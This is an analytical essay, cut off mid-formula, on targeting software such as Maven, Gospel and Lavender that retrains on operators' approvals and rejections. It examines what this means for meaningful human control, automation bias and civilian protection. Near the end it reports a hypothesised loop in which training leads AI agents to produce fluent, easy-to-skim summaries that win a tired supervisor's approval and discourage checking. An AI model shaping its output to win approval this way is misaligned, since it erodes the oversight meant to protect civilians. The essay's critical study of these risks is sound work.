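# Targeting software that learns from operators' approvals and rejections, and meaningful human control

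## How software recommends targets and where a person decides

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends actions, while a person formally decides. Armed forces have used such systems for decades, in supply and maintenance as well as in combat. In targeting, the software recommends buildings, vehicles or people that military staff might attack, and each recommendation is called a nomination. The operator is the person who approves, changes or rejects a nomination, whether a junior analyst, a targeting officer or a commander.

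Each approval or rejection can leave a record, and developers can use these records to retrain the software's model, which means updating it with data from after it went into use. The operator's past decisions then influence which targets the software later recommends. This bears on a long-running debate about "meaningful human control", the standard that people, not machines, must in substance decide on the use of force. Diplomats and scholars disagree about exactly what the standard requires. Armed forces that use targeting software usually respond to concerns about human control by pointing out that the operator can reject a recommendation.

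Older decision-support systems follow fixed rules. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program finds statistical patterns in large sets of examples and applies them to new cases. Such a system may describe where vehicles are, predict where they will be tonight, or prescribe which one to strike and with what. The recommender is the part that selects, scores or ranks what the operator sees. In one common design, it scores every candidate and shows the operator only those above a set threshold, so no person sees the rest.

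### One nomination, from sensor to strike

Targeting procedures differ between armed forces. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing the means of attack, executing the mission, and assessing the result. The phases overlap, and staff often go back a step. An invented case, a warehouse that may hold rockets, shows where people take part.

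The process starts with sensor data. A drone films a district, a satellite photographs it, and an intercept unit records phone calls nearby. People have already decided where to point the cameras and which feeds to load. An operator can ask for another pass or discard a bad feed.

The next step is detection. A computer-vision model trained on images that people labelled draws a box around a long vehicle in the yard and labels it a rocket launcher. The analyst can confirm the label, correct it to "crane truck", delete it, or never look at it. If the model misses a launcher, no box appears, so the analyst has nothing to reject. Only someone watching the raw video would find that error.

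Detection establishes at most that an object shaped like a launcher stood in a warehouse yard. Identification means finding out whose object it is and what the warehouse is used for. The software may link the address to a suspected fighter's phone, or score the building for likely military use. The analyst can accept the link, look for an independent second source, mark the link as doubtful, or drop the matter.

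If the warehouse is still a candidate after this, it joins a ranked list of nominations. An operator with time for thirty files will probably never open the fortieth. When she opens a file, she can pass it on, change it (to a different part of the building or a different category of target) or reject it. Leaving the warehouse's file unopened has the same immediate effect as rejecting it, but she has formed no view about the warehouse.

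Legal advisers then consider whether the law permits the attack, and other staff estimate how many civilians the blast would reach, which software can also do. The reviewers can accept the estimate, ask for fresh imagery, propose a smaller weapon or a later hour, or advise against the strike. The file then goes to a commander with the authority to approve it, who can agree, attach conditions, send it back or refuse. During the strike, the crew may still be able to abort if a bus pulls up outside. Afterwards, analysts compare new images with old ones, perhaps using damage-detection software whose output they can accept or correct. Rubble can confirm that the bomb hit the warehouse without showing whether there were rockets inside.

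An operator overrides a recommendation by rejecting or changing it. In the warehouse case, operators can do this for different reasons. The analyst who relabels the launcher as a crane truck thinks the software misidentified it. The commander who refuses the strike may think the software is right about the rockets but judge the danger to the neighbours too great.

Intelligence personnel perform roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting, according to an estimate by the targeting researcher Merel Ekelhof that Nadibaidze and colleagues cite. By the time a file reaches the commander with formal authority, analysts and software have settled most of its contents.

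### What the law asks of the person who approves

An approval bears on three duties under the law of armed conflict.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, and must tell them apart from civilians and civilian objects. For the warehouse, that means judging whether it really is a rocket store. Proportionality forbids attacking even a real rocket store if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The law gives no formula for that comparison, so somebody has to judge it. Precautions require attackers to verify the target as far as feasible, choose a weapon and a time that spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

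A recommender's score for military use bears mainly on distinction. Even a high score doesn't show who lives nearby. Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that the law allows people to rely on automated tools when making these judgements, and equally wide agreement that this reliance has some limit because humans remain responsible. Where the limit lies is much less clear. They ask whether probabilistic advice might erode duties that depend on the circumstances of a single attack.

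### Maven, Gospel and Lavender

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software platform for intelligence and targeting. It combines many data feeds on one map, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS that draws partly on unpublished documents from the contractor Palantir. The US command for the Middle East fed 179 data sources into it in 2024. Computer-vision models find objects in satellite images or drone video and mark them with yellow boxes, and human analysts review and validate the labels. Nadibaidze and colleagues add that blue boxes mark no-strike zones such as civilian infrastructure.

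A user can then select a detected target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could strike it, comparing factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The user can order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects. Maven therefore recommends possible targets and, in a separate step, ways to strike them.

CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour. The evidence for speed is strong. US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, and in exercises in 2023 and 2024 a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell with more than 2,000. But a claim about rigour would need a rate of mistaken nominations, and these figures measure only output and staffing. American officials stress the human check. After more than 85 strikes in Iraq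 and Syria in February 2024, the command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said that Maven had helped to find potential targets, but that people had double-checked its recommendations and it had not made the decisions to strike.

Israel's Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other physical objects as possible targets. In a public statement, the Israel Defense Forces describe it as a tool that combines large amounts of data and suggests objects for an analyst to research (IDF, 2024). *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the London defence institute RUSI, lists drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data among the inputs of the directorate that uses Gospel. The logic resembles that of a shopping site's recommendations. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an analyst interested in a certain man may also be interested in a certain place,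 which in Gaza would probably be his family home.

Lavender processes information about people, and accounts of it conflict. Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*, summarises an investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 and Local Call. Their anonymous intelligence sources said that the system learned the characteristics of known militants, gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Meyer notes that his magazine, Fortune, could not verify the sources. The Jerusalem Post, relaying later reporting by the Washington Post, also describes scores, which could rise if a person shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or frequently changed address and phone number. It says the estimates fed into Gospel, which analysts could query.

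The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organises existing intelligence, and denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It says an analyst must examine every suggestion independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a separate operational commander decides on the strike after an individual assessment of the expected civilian harm. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite one reading that would resolve part of the dispute, in which the military may have meant Lavender as a store of intelligence, but staff came to treat it during the war as a way of validating targets.

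### When approval takes seconds

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. If it mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it.

The same equipment can be a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, a human operator decides whether to engage the target that the system has selected, but in "auto-fire" mode the system engages it alone. They conclude that the category often depends less on the software itself than on configuration, rules of engagement and command. They also warn that a decision-support system can effectively become an autonomous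 weapon if the operator only passively approves what it recommends.

Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), an excerpt from the +972 investigation, cites one source who said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the target was male. The investigation's sources put the Lavender system's accuracy at 90 percent. If that rate held across 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong, and checking the target's sex would have caught only the women among them.

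A commander may need very little time to make a meaningful decision about a file on which a good analyst has spent two days. The allegation is serious because this earlier work was reportedly missing too. According to the same report, officers were not required to examine the raw intelligence behind a name, but the IDF's published procedure requires that examination. The two sides therefore disagree much more about what happens in practice, which outsiders cannot inspect, than about what a sound procedure would look like. Opinio Juris takes the middle position that the tools might be a useful start if there were enough analysts to do further work on each recommended person and place.

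Even an operator with enough time can trust the machine too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than the alternative. Both are hard to observe from outside because they depend on how accurate the advice is. Suppose operators reject or change 2 percent of recommendations, a figure called the override rate. They could be catching every error if 2 percent of the recommendations are wrong, but if 20 percent are wrong, they are approving at least nine out of ten errors.

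The description so far has assumed that the software doesn't change while people are judging its output. If a detector stays the same, an analyst might learn over some months that it confuses crane trucks with launchers, and allow for that. There is little public information on whether any of the three systems learns from its operators' choices. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender's model during operations. But a model can learn from validated labels and rejected nominations, and it would then be learning from the person who is meant to check it.

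## Turning approvals and rejections into training data

A log entry that holds only the word "rejected" is almost useless for training. Developers also need to know what information the software had, what it recommended and what the operator did instead. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller record for software that recommends treatments to doctors and nurses. It contains the patient's situation, the recommendation, the response (accept, change or reject), the action the clinician took, the clinician's identity, the organisation's circumstances and the patient's outcome some weeks later.

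The warehouse case would fit the same record. The situation is everything the software had on the building when the analyst opened the file, such as the drone images and the link to a suspected fighter's phone. The recommendation is to treat the building as a rocket store. If she rejects it and asks for another drone pass, that is recorded as the action taken. The organisation's circumstances might include the rules of engagement in force that day. For Singh and colleagues, this field holds the payment contract, because a clinic paid for every visit has a reason to refer patients onward.

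The action the operator takes instead matters because a rejection alone shows only that the operator preferred something else. A changed recommendation is even more useful. According to Singh and colleagues, it shows that the clinician preferred her own version, that the original was roughly right, and in which direction to correct it. A targeting officer who moves the aim point from the main hall to the yard provides all three pieces of information in one decision.

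Medicine and targeting differ most in the last field. A clinic can measure blood pressure after 30 days and count hospital admissions within 90. The military equivalent is an outcome check, which compares a decision with independent evidence of what the target was and what the strike did. Armed forces can't always do this. If the analyst rejects the warehouse, perhaps nobody will ever search it, and even a strike may not show whether it held rockets. Without this check, the operator's response is the only label developers have, so they end up counting a recommendation as correct if an operator approved it.

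### What retraining can change

Developers can use these records to update different parts of a decision-support system. When an analyst changes "rocket launcher" to "crane truck", they can add the corrected picture to the detector's training examples. Approving or rejecting a nomination can change the ranking by raising or lowering the scores of places with similar features. A run of rejections might raise the threshold, so that operators see fewer nominations. Developers can also build a profile from a named operator's decisions, which may describe what she tends to approve or how reliable her judgement is.

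An operator's decision can make the software less accurate if it updates the wrong part. A commander who refuses to strike a warehouse in order to protect the neighbours hasn't disputed that it stores rockets. If developers record his refusal as "not a rocket store", they give the model a false example, and it may score the next real rocket store too low.

Developers also choose when the software changes. In periodic retraining, they collect records for some weeks, then train and release a new version, and the software stays the same between releases. In continuous updating, each decision can change the software immediately, so analysts on the night shift may get different recommendations from those on the day shift. Singh and colleagues prefer periodic retraining for new systems because it is more stable. They suggest updating the estimates of clinicians' competence weekly and the estimates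 of which treatments are best monthly, with a joint recalculation every quarter. A system can also combine the two methods, for instance with a detector that changes twice a year and a threshold that changes every hour.

### A rule that updates after every decision

Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, publish a very simple rule for continuous updating. NPO is software for large data centres, where operators decide whether to take a faulty link or switch out of service. It keeps a score between 0 and 1, called R, for each kind of situation in which it might recommend an action. After an operator responds, it calculates:

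new score = R + η(y − R)

The letter y stands for the response, with 1 for an approval and 0 for an override. The learning rate η (eta) sets how far a single response moves the score. With η = 0.1, the score moves a tenth of the way towards the response. Starting from 0.60, three approvals and an override have this effect:

| Response | Calculation | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.60 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.60) | 0.640 |
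| Approval | 0.64 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.64) | 0.676 |
| Approval | 0.676 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.676) | 0.708 |
| Override | 0.7084 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.7084) | 0.638 |

Suppose the score is for nominations of the type "long vehicle in a warehouse yard". With a score of 0.60, these nominations reach operators only if the threshold is lower, say 0.50. Three approvals would raise the score above 0.70, but one override would then bring it back below. The override moves the score more than twice as far as the approval before it, because 0.7 is further from 0 than from 1. Two more approvals would lift the score above 0.70 again, but if the threshold has meanwhile risen to 0.70, operators no longer see these nominations and can't approve them.

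NPO also learns from operators who express no opinion. A neutral response counts as 0.5, and a skipped recommendation counts as a value between 0.2 and 0.4, so skipping is treated as mild disapproval. With a value of 0.3, one skip would lower the score from 0.708 to 0.668. If a military designer copied this rule and counted unopened files as skipped, an analyst who ran out of time before opening the warehouse file would lower the score of similar nominations.

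Over many decisions the score settles near the average response. If operators approve 70 percent of a certain kind of recommendation and override the rest, the score stays near 0.7 whether or not the operators are right. Gaikwad and Doke also claim that the gap between score and response shrinks to zero. That can hold only where operators are nearly unanimous, since a score of 0.7 still differs from every approval by 0.3 and from every override by 0.7.

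A separate component picks the threshold from five options between 0.5 and 0.9. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between options whose success rates are uncertain. For each threshold, it counts recent approvals as successes and overrides as failures. Before each choice, it randomly draws a plausible success rate for every threshold based on these counts, then uses the threshold with the highest draw. A threshold with 18 approvals and 2 overrides will nearly always beat one with 60 approvals and 40 overrides. A threshold with only two or three decisions has a wide range of plausible rates, so its draw is sometimes the highest and the component tries it.

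These counts include only recommendations that operators saw, so in a targeting system, a strict threshold might hide ten genuine rocket stores without adding a failure to the counts. The method also doesn't protect against operators who approve everything, because all five thresholds then look almost perfect and the counts give no reason to choose a strict one.

NPO does have a safeguard that operators' responses can't change. A separate set of fixed rules filters every recommendation before anyone sees it and blocks, for example, the removal of a link with too little backup. A list of protected sites could do the same job in a targeting system.

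The evidence that NPO's learning works comes from simulation. Gaikwad and Doke wrote a program to simulate the operator, which compared the software's score with a preset correct score. It usually overrode the software when the gap was large, approved when the scores were close, and gave a neutral response or skipped when the gap was in between. Over hundreds of rounds, disagreement fell when the software learned from overrides and didn't change when it didn't learn from them, and the threshold settled between 0.7 and 0.8. This is roughly what one would expect from a simulated operator whose responses follow the right answer, with some noise. It is weak evidence of how people would respond when they are tired, rushed or inclined to trust the machine.

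They also report that over 12 months of real use, operators pressed the override button 16 times, for less than 1 percent of recommendations, and each press triggered retraining. Repair times for one class of incident fell by a third on average. These figures don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of having the software at all, and a low override rate doesn't by itself show that the advice was accurate. Gaikwad and Doke treat operators' feedback as trustworthy because engineers formally investigate failures in data centres and would discover bad overrides, but in targeting, a wrongly rejected nomination may never prompt an investigation.

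### Why the operator said no

NPO's rule gives every override a value of 0, whatever the reason. Singh and colleagues object to this. They imagine that software advises three clinicians to start a heart-failure patient on an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that cuts the risk of hospital admission for heart failure by about 26 percent. An experienced doctor checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, and accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training agrees with the evidence but has never started the drug on his own, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts because she accepts 95 percent of what the software recommends. A simple count gives two votes for the drug and one against, although only the doctor's response gives much evidence of whether the advice was right.

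The paper sorts overrides into five types by cause, and each type calls for a different update. The paper's own cases all come from clinics, so the warehouse cases in the table are invented.

| Type | Cause of the override | Illustration from targeting | What to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The person knows something the software doesn't | An analyst has just heard that an aid agency rented the warehouse last week | The description of the situation, so that it covers such facts |
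| Judgement | The person has the same facts and disagrees | An experienced analyst thinks the "launcher" is a crane truck | The estimated value of the recommendation |
| Workflow | The person agrees but lacks the time or means | No aircraft is free before dawn | Nothing, and developers leave the case out of the training data |
| Protocol | A standing rule takes precedence | Strikes near a school need approval from a higher headquarters | The record of the organisation's circumstances |
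| Capability | The person lacks the skill or confidence to act on the advice | A new analyst can't read radar images, so he rejects every nomination based on them | The estimate of that person's competence |

The scheme doesn't fit targeting perfectly. A commander who fears for the neighbours is judging the risk of civilian harm, which is a separate legal question from whether there were any rockets. A model that assigns one overall value to each recommendation would mix his concern with another officer's doubt about the rockets.

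Operators also don't say which type of override they are making, so Singh and colleagues would infer it from what the operator did instead, whether she often rejects this kind of advice, what more experienced colleagues do in similar cases, and any reason she picks from a short menu. Their software would then assign each type a probability, perhaps 60 percent for judgement and 30 percent for context, with the rest spread over the other types. They want the menu to take one or two clicks, because even ten seconds of form-filling per recommendation would be too much in a busy clinic.

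### Giving competent people more weight

To learn from these choices, Singh and colleagues adapt the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking options from a series of pairwise comparisons. Developers of chatbots use the same model to learn from people who compare two answers. In simplified notation, the probability that a person prefers her own action a to the recommendation r is:

P(a over r) = σ(β × [V(a) − V(r)])

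V is the value of an action in the given situation and organisation. The function σ (sigma) turns any number into a probability, so that equal values give 50 percent and a large advantage for a gives nearly 100 percent. The factor β (beta) expresses how reliably the person picks the better option, and it grows with her competence κ (kappa), which runs from 0 to 1:

β = β₀ + β₁κ

In an invented example, β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2.5 and the alternative is worth one point more than the recommendation. The formula predicts that a novice with a competence of 0.2 (β = 1) will choose the better action 73 percent of the time, and an expert with a competence of 1 (β = 3) will choose it 95 percent of the time. Training works in reverse, starting from recorded choices and searching for the values of V that make them most probable, with extra weight on the choices of competent people.

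The weighting is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system stops giving advice that is correct but difficult to carry out. In their example, 35 of 50 clinicians have little experience with heart-failure drugs and refer the patient to a cardiologist, while the 15 competent ones start the drug. A model that gives all 50 equal weight learns to rank referral above the drug. Something similar could happen in targeting. Software might recommend using a smaller bomb at a later hour, when the street is empty. If most staff find this hard to arrange and keep substituting the standard weapon, a model that treats every override alike would gradually stop recommending the option that spares civilians.

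Weighting helps only if the weights differ enough. In the training formula, β appears twice, once as the weight on a decision and once inside σ, so each person's initial influence on the model is proportional to β squared. With the invented numbers above, the experts' combined influence is 15 × 3² = 135 and the others' is 35 × 1² = 35, so the model favors the drug. If β were 1.5 for experts and 1.1 for everyone else, the totals would be about 34 and 42, and the model would favor referral despite the weighting. Singh and colleagues give no values for these constants.

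The harder problem is finding out who is competent. Singh and colleagues' software starts from credentials and years of experience, then checks how well its current estimates of V predict each person's choices. People whose choices it predicts well get a higher competence score, which gives them more influence over the next version of V. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this is circular, because agreeing with the model counts as evidence of competence. Their remedy is to test the finished model against patients' outcomes and discard it if the actions it favours are associated with worse results. This test requires careful statistics, since a patient who is hospitalised after a referral might have been hospitalised anyway.

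An armed force would often lack the outcome data needed for such a test. An analyst who kept correctly rejecting bad nominations could then look the same as one who didn't understand them, and her decisions would be given less weight.

*Learning from Disagreement* is a proposal that grew out of work in a functioning clinical service. Singh and colleagues report no results and describe validation as under way. They also name failures that weighting wouldn't prevent, including biases the experts share. The method needs a lot of data. They estimate that 50 clinicians would produce 500,000 to 750,000 records in six months, far more decisions than most targeting staffs could be expected to make about individual nominations.

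### What is public about targeting systems

Public accounts of Maven, Gospel and Lavender don't show that any of them retrains on commanders' decisions to strike. The available evidence concerns earlier steps in targeting, in which analysts correct image labels or judge whether a person or object is of interest.

The evidence on Maven concerns the image labels that analysts validate, and CSIS doesn't report whether their corrections go back into training. An analyst who confirms that a yellow box contains a truck is identifying the object, not recommending an attack on it. From 2022 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency produced the computer-vision models, while a different Pentagon office managed the platform's text functions and paid for its licences. Corrections could have passed between the two organisations, but an analyst's click wouldn't necessarily have changed the vision models.

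Palantir, Maven's main software contractor, advertises learning from users' decisions in general. Its brochure *Connecting AI and Machine Learning with Operations* (2022) promotes Foundry, a platform for linking an organisation's data and models. In the brochure's example, engineers at an invented logistics company decide when to service aircraft parts. Foundry stores each decision and makes it available for labelling and training, so that data scientists can improve the models. Palantir calls this "continuous learning" and lists defence among the industries whose real projects inspired the example. Documents that CSIS saw describe Maven as running on Palantir's platform, so Maven may well have the technical means to learn this way. But a sales brochure about aircraft maintenance can't establish whether the US military uses those means to train targeting models.

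The most direct evidence comes from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. *From Traffic Analysis to Artificial Intelligence*, by three of its officers whom the Israeli military identifies only as G., G. and L., describes how the unit's Data Analytics Center uses machine learning. In this method, an analyst no longer writes search rules but gives the software examples of objects that belong to known terrorist cells, and it recommends others that behaved similarly. She then tells it which recommendations were good, and the results improve from round to round.

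This is almost the simplest form of learning from an operator's responses, and the description comes from the organisation that does it. But the analyst is judging intelligence leads, and the account does not discuss approving strikes. It is also unclear how long the learning lasts, and whether her feedback refines only her own search or changes a model that her colleagues also use. G. and colleagues are more explicit about lasting changes in language software. Staff spent thousands of hours labelling data, and the Center made labelling part of their daily work so that the tools would keep improving.

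A remark by another Unit 8200 officer relates more closely to targeting. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* covers a talk at Tel Aviv University by the unit's head of data science and AI, named only as Colonel Yoav. He described how his unit had found Hamas commanders during the fighting in Gaza in May 2021. The software started from groups of known people, worked out who was close to them, ranked the results and applied thresholds. The newspaper quotes him as saying that the unit would then "use intelligence officers' feedback to improve the algorithm". He said the new methods had helped produce 200 new targets in the ten-day operation.

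The quotation is therefore real and has a named source, but it is one clause in a newspaper report. Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, a second report on the talk, also mentions the 200 targets and describes a system that finds dangerous people from a list of people already incriminated, but it doesn't mention feedback. Both reports say that the unit updated its systems about 150 times during the operation, or 15 times a day. Many of these updates could have been ordinary repairs rather than continuous learning, because in The Jerusalem Post the colonel mentions them while talking about unusual cases and keeping the systems running.

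It is also uncertain which system he meant. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) discusses what appears to be the same talk, which it dates to February 2023, and concludes that the tool was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. It identifies the technique as positive unlabelled learning. The software takes a set of people whom the military already suspects of belonging to an armed group and searches a much larger, unlabelled population for people who resemble them. If analysts' confirmations were added to the first set, the next search would also pick out people who resemble the newly confirmed ones, but Human Rights Watch doesn't report that this happens. According to the press accounts it cites, officers set Lavender's threshold, unlike in NPO, where software picks it.

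The colonel's remark and RUSI's finding could both be accurate, though they seem to conflict. RUSI found no indication of a process for correcting Lavender during operations, but this was a lack of evidence about the later war, and the colonel was talking about 2021 and perhaps about a different tool. The feedback he described also came from intelligence officers, who may have had no part in approving strikes.

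According to the NZ Herald, an analyst checks Gospel's recommendations before any strike, and a senior officer places those that pass in a "target bank" for possible attack. Rejections at this stage would be valuable training data because they show what a trained analyst doesn't consider a target.

In 2021 the Israeli military apparently kept no records of intelligence that analysts had examined and judged not to be a target. According to JINSA's *Gaza Conflict 2021 Assessment* (2021), it therefore lacked data for teaching its algorithms what a non-target looks like. The assessment, by a Washington think tank that promotes security ties between the United States and Israel, is mostly admiring about the military's use of AI. It describes a "virtuous cycle" in which algorithms found targets faster as they learned patterns from existing data. The military may have started keeping records of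 these rejections since.

JINSA doesn't say how the algorithms learned, so the effect of the missing rejections can only be inferred. If they used NPO's rule, for example, y would be 1 every time in a log containing only approvals. Ten approvals would then raise a score from 0.60 to 0.86, even if analysts had rejected the same kind of nomination thirty times in between.

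## How learning from operators can change later decisions

An analyst who has worked with a recommender for six months probably checks it less than she did in her first week, even if the software has learned nothing from her. Retraining has effects of its own, but critics could easily mistake this decline for one of them.

No public study measures either process in a fielded targeting system. The relevant theory and experiments come from medicine, policing, online platforms and a packing puzzle, so applying them to targeting is an inference.

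### Less checking without any learning

People tend to monitor a machine less closely as it becomes more reliable. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) cites a 2010 paper by Parasuraman and Manzey for this tendency. It also argues that an organisation that sees work flowing smoothly has a reason to raise its quotas, which leaves each person less time to verify anything. The 2026 paper doesn't measure this effect.

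The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when a correction took extra work. If approving the warehouse takes one click and rejecting it requires a written justification, the interface alone favours approval.

Operators' skill may decline as well. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a person whose skill grows with practice and fades when the machine does the work. If she always delegates the same share of the work, her skill settles at a single level. If she delegates more whenever the machine's results look better than her own, small differences in her initial skill or reliance can lead to very different long-run outcomes, and she may end up performing worse than if she had never had the machine. This is a mathematical model,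 and evidence that people lose decision-making skill in this way is still "nascent", according to *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026). Researchers haven't yet settled how to measure the loss rigorously.

### One override rate with two explanations

Suppose software produces 1,000 nominations a month and 100 of them are wrong. Operators catch 80 percent of the errors in the files they check. They never reject a correct nomination, and they approve everything they don't check. The table compares this starting point with two later situations.

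| Situation | Wrong nominations | Share of files checked | Overrides | Override rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators check everything | 100 | 100% | 80 | 8% | 20 |
| Operators check a random quarter | 100 | 25% | 20 | 2% | 80 |
| The software improves and operators check everything | 25 | 100% | 20 | 2% | 5 |

Headquarters would see the override rate fall from 8 to 2 percent in both later situations. Wrong approvals would have quadrupled if operators had stopped looking at three quarters of the files, but fallen by three quarters if the software had improved. A contractor who saw only the override rate could in good faith present either case as evidence that the software was getting better.

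The override rate can also affect how many files operators check, because those who rarely find errors may conclude that they can safely check fewer. Suppose the share of files they check each month is ten times the previous month's override rate. The software still makes 100 errors per 1,000 nominations, and operators start by checking half the files. They find 40 errors, an override rate of 4 percent, so the next month they check 40 percent of files. They then find 32 errors, so they check 32 percent the month after. The share checked keeps falling by a fifth each month and is about 3 percent after a year. Wrong approvals rise from 60 to 68 to 74 a month and eventually approach 100, even though the software's error rate has not changed.

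The factor of ten is invented, and the result depends on it. At a factor of 12.5, the share of files checked would stay constant, and at 15 it would rise until operators checked every file. But the staff's reasoning is wrong whatever the factor, because they take finding few errors as evidence that there are few, when they found fewer because they checked less.

### What retraining adds

Retraining can improve the software. When operators check every file, their overrides give developers 80 correctly labelled errors to learn from, and a fall from 100 errors to 25 is the improvement one would hope for. Problems arise when operators record decisions without much checking.

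**Unchecked approvals become positive examples.** A positive example is a case that developers label as belonging to the category the model should find. If they treat every approval as a positive example, they get 920 with full checking, of which 20 (2.2 percent) are false. With only a quarter of the files checked, they get 980, of which 80 (8.2 percent) are false.

False examples do more damage when they resemble each other. Suppose that all 100 wrong nominations are crane trucks in warehouse yards and that the software also nominates 50 real launchers in similar yards, so only a third of the nominations are right. If operators check every nomination, they approve 70 of the 150, or 47 percent. If they check only a quarter, they approve 130, or 87 percent. In the second case, a rule such as NPO's, which moves a score towards the average response, would treat a long vehicle in a yard as a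 very strong sign of a launcher.

Singh and colleagues list uncritical acceptance by clinicians among the failures that their method doesn't automatically prevent. Their software can in principle detect a clinician who accepts nearly everything, but only after patients' outcomes have accumulated. Until then, the software gives her acceptances as much weight as a careful doctor's, so the early updates favour whatever it already recommended.

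**Rejected kinds of nomination disappear.** Operators can't change their minds about a kind of case once the threshold hides it from them. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem. They imagine an organisation whose clinicians habitually refer too few patients to heart specialists. The clinicians' overrides lower the score for such referrals, so the software suggests them less often. The few patients who needed a specialist get worse, but this appears in the data as general decline, not as the result of a missing referral. All the usual indicators still look healthy, because the override rate is low, the model is internally consistent and the estimates of clinicians' competence are stable.

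In targeting, a team that can't read radar images might reject every nomination based on them for a month. The software would learn to stop making these nominations, so a trained radar analyst who joined later wouldn't see any. If operators wrongly approve a kind of nomination, it keeps appearing and a careful operator may eventually notice the mistake, which can't happen once a wrongly rejected kind has disappeared. Fewer nominations are not necessarily safer for civilians, because the missing ones could include real rocket stores, or proposals to strike at an hour when the street is empty.

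**Thresholds drift towards whatever gets approved.** Suppose 5 percent of nominations are wrong under a strict threshold and 15 percent under a loose one. If operators check every nomination and catch four in five errors, they override 4 and 12 percent, and software that compares the two rates will soon choose the strict threshold. If they check only a tenth of nominations, the rates fall to 0.4 and 1.2 percent. The strict threshold still looks slightly better, but the software needs far more decisions to detect the difference. If its designers also reward it for each approved target, even a small reward could lead it to choose the loose threshold. The same operators would then receive more nominations and have less time for each. A sceptical team's overrides can also push the threshold so high that the software drops good but uncertain nominations.

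Gaikwad and Doke found a mild version of the problem in their NPO simulations. The measure that the software used to tune its threshold improved steadily, but the software's recommendations didn't necessarily match the simulated operator's preferences any better.

**When developers pool records, one unit's tolerance for weak evidence can change what another unit sees.** Suppose one unit reviews 9,000 nominations of people connected to a known fighter by a single phone link, and approves 95 percent. A second unit, which normally requires another source, reviews 1,000 such nominations and approves 40 percent. If developers pool the records, the overall approval rate is 89.5 percent, and the second unit starts to see these nominations near the top of its list. The first unit may have had good reasons for its tolerance, such as being under rocket fire at the time, but the score won't reflect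 them unless developers record the circumstances and train the software on them.

Giving experienced people more weight can make this worse. Singh and colleagues call it amplification bias when the most competent clinicians share a mistaken habit, for instance because they trained in the same region, and the model learns it faster than it would if everyone had equal weight. Checking the model's internal consistency won't reveal the problem, so they recommend comparing the model with outside guidelines, other sites and patients' outcomes.

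**Software may come to favour presentations that win approval.** This effect requires a stronger assumption than the others, which can all arise when software only learns to predict what operators will approve. The training objective must reward approval itself, and the software must control something that affects approval, such as the wording of a summary or which image appears first. A language model that writes the target file might have such control, but a detector that draws boxes around vehicles does not.

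*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how this could happen with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because its justification reads fluently. If developers count this as a success, training can favour confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. The paper describes this as a potential loop and reports no observed case. In the warehouse case, a file that opens with a sharp image and a score of 0.93 would probably win more approvals than one that opens with a report of families carrying bedding inside. Training could reinforce this without anyone intending it. If the objective counts approvals over many months, training could even favour presentations that make operators less inclined to check the next file.

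### What repeated retraining settles on

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it predicts. A prediction of approval can be performative too, because an operator who sees a high score may be more willing to approve the target.

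The paper's simplest example is a biased coin, which can be adapted to targeting. For one kind of nomination, let the probability that an operator approves be:

P(approve) = 0.5 + μ + εθ

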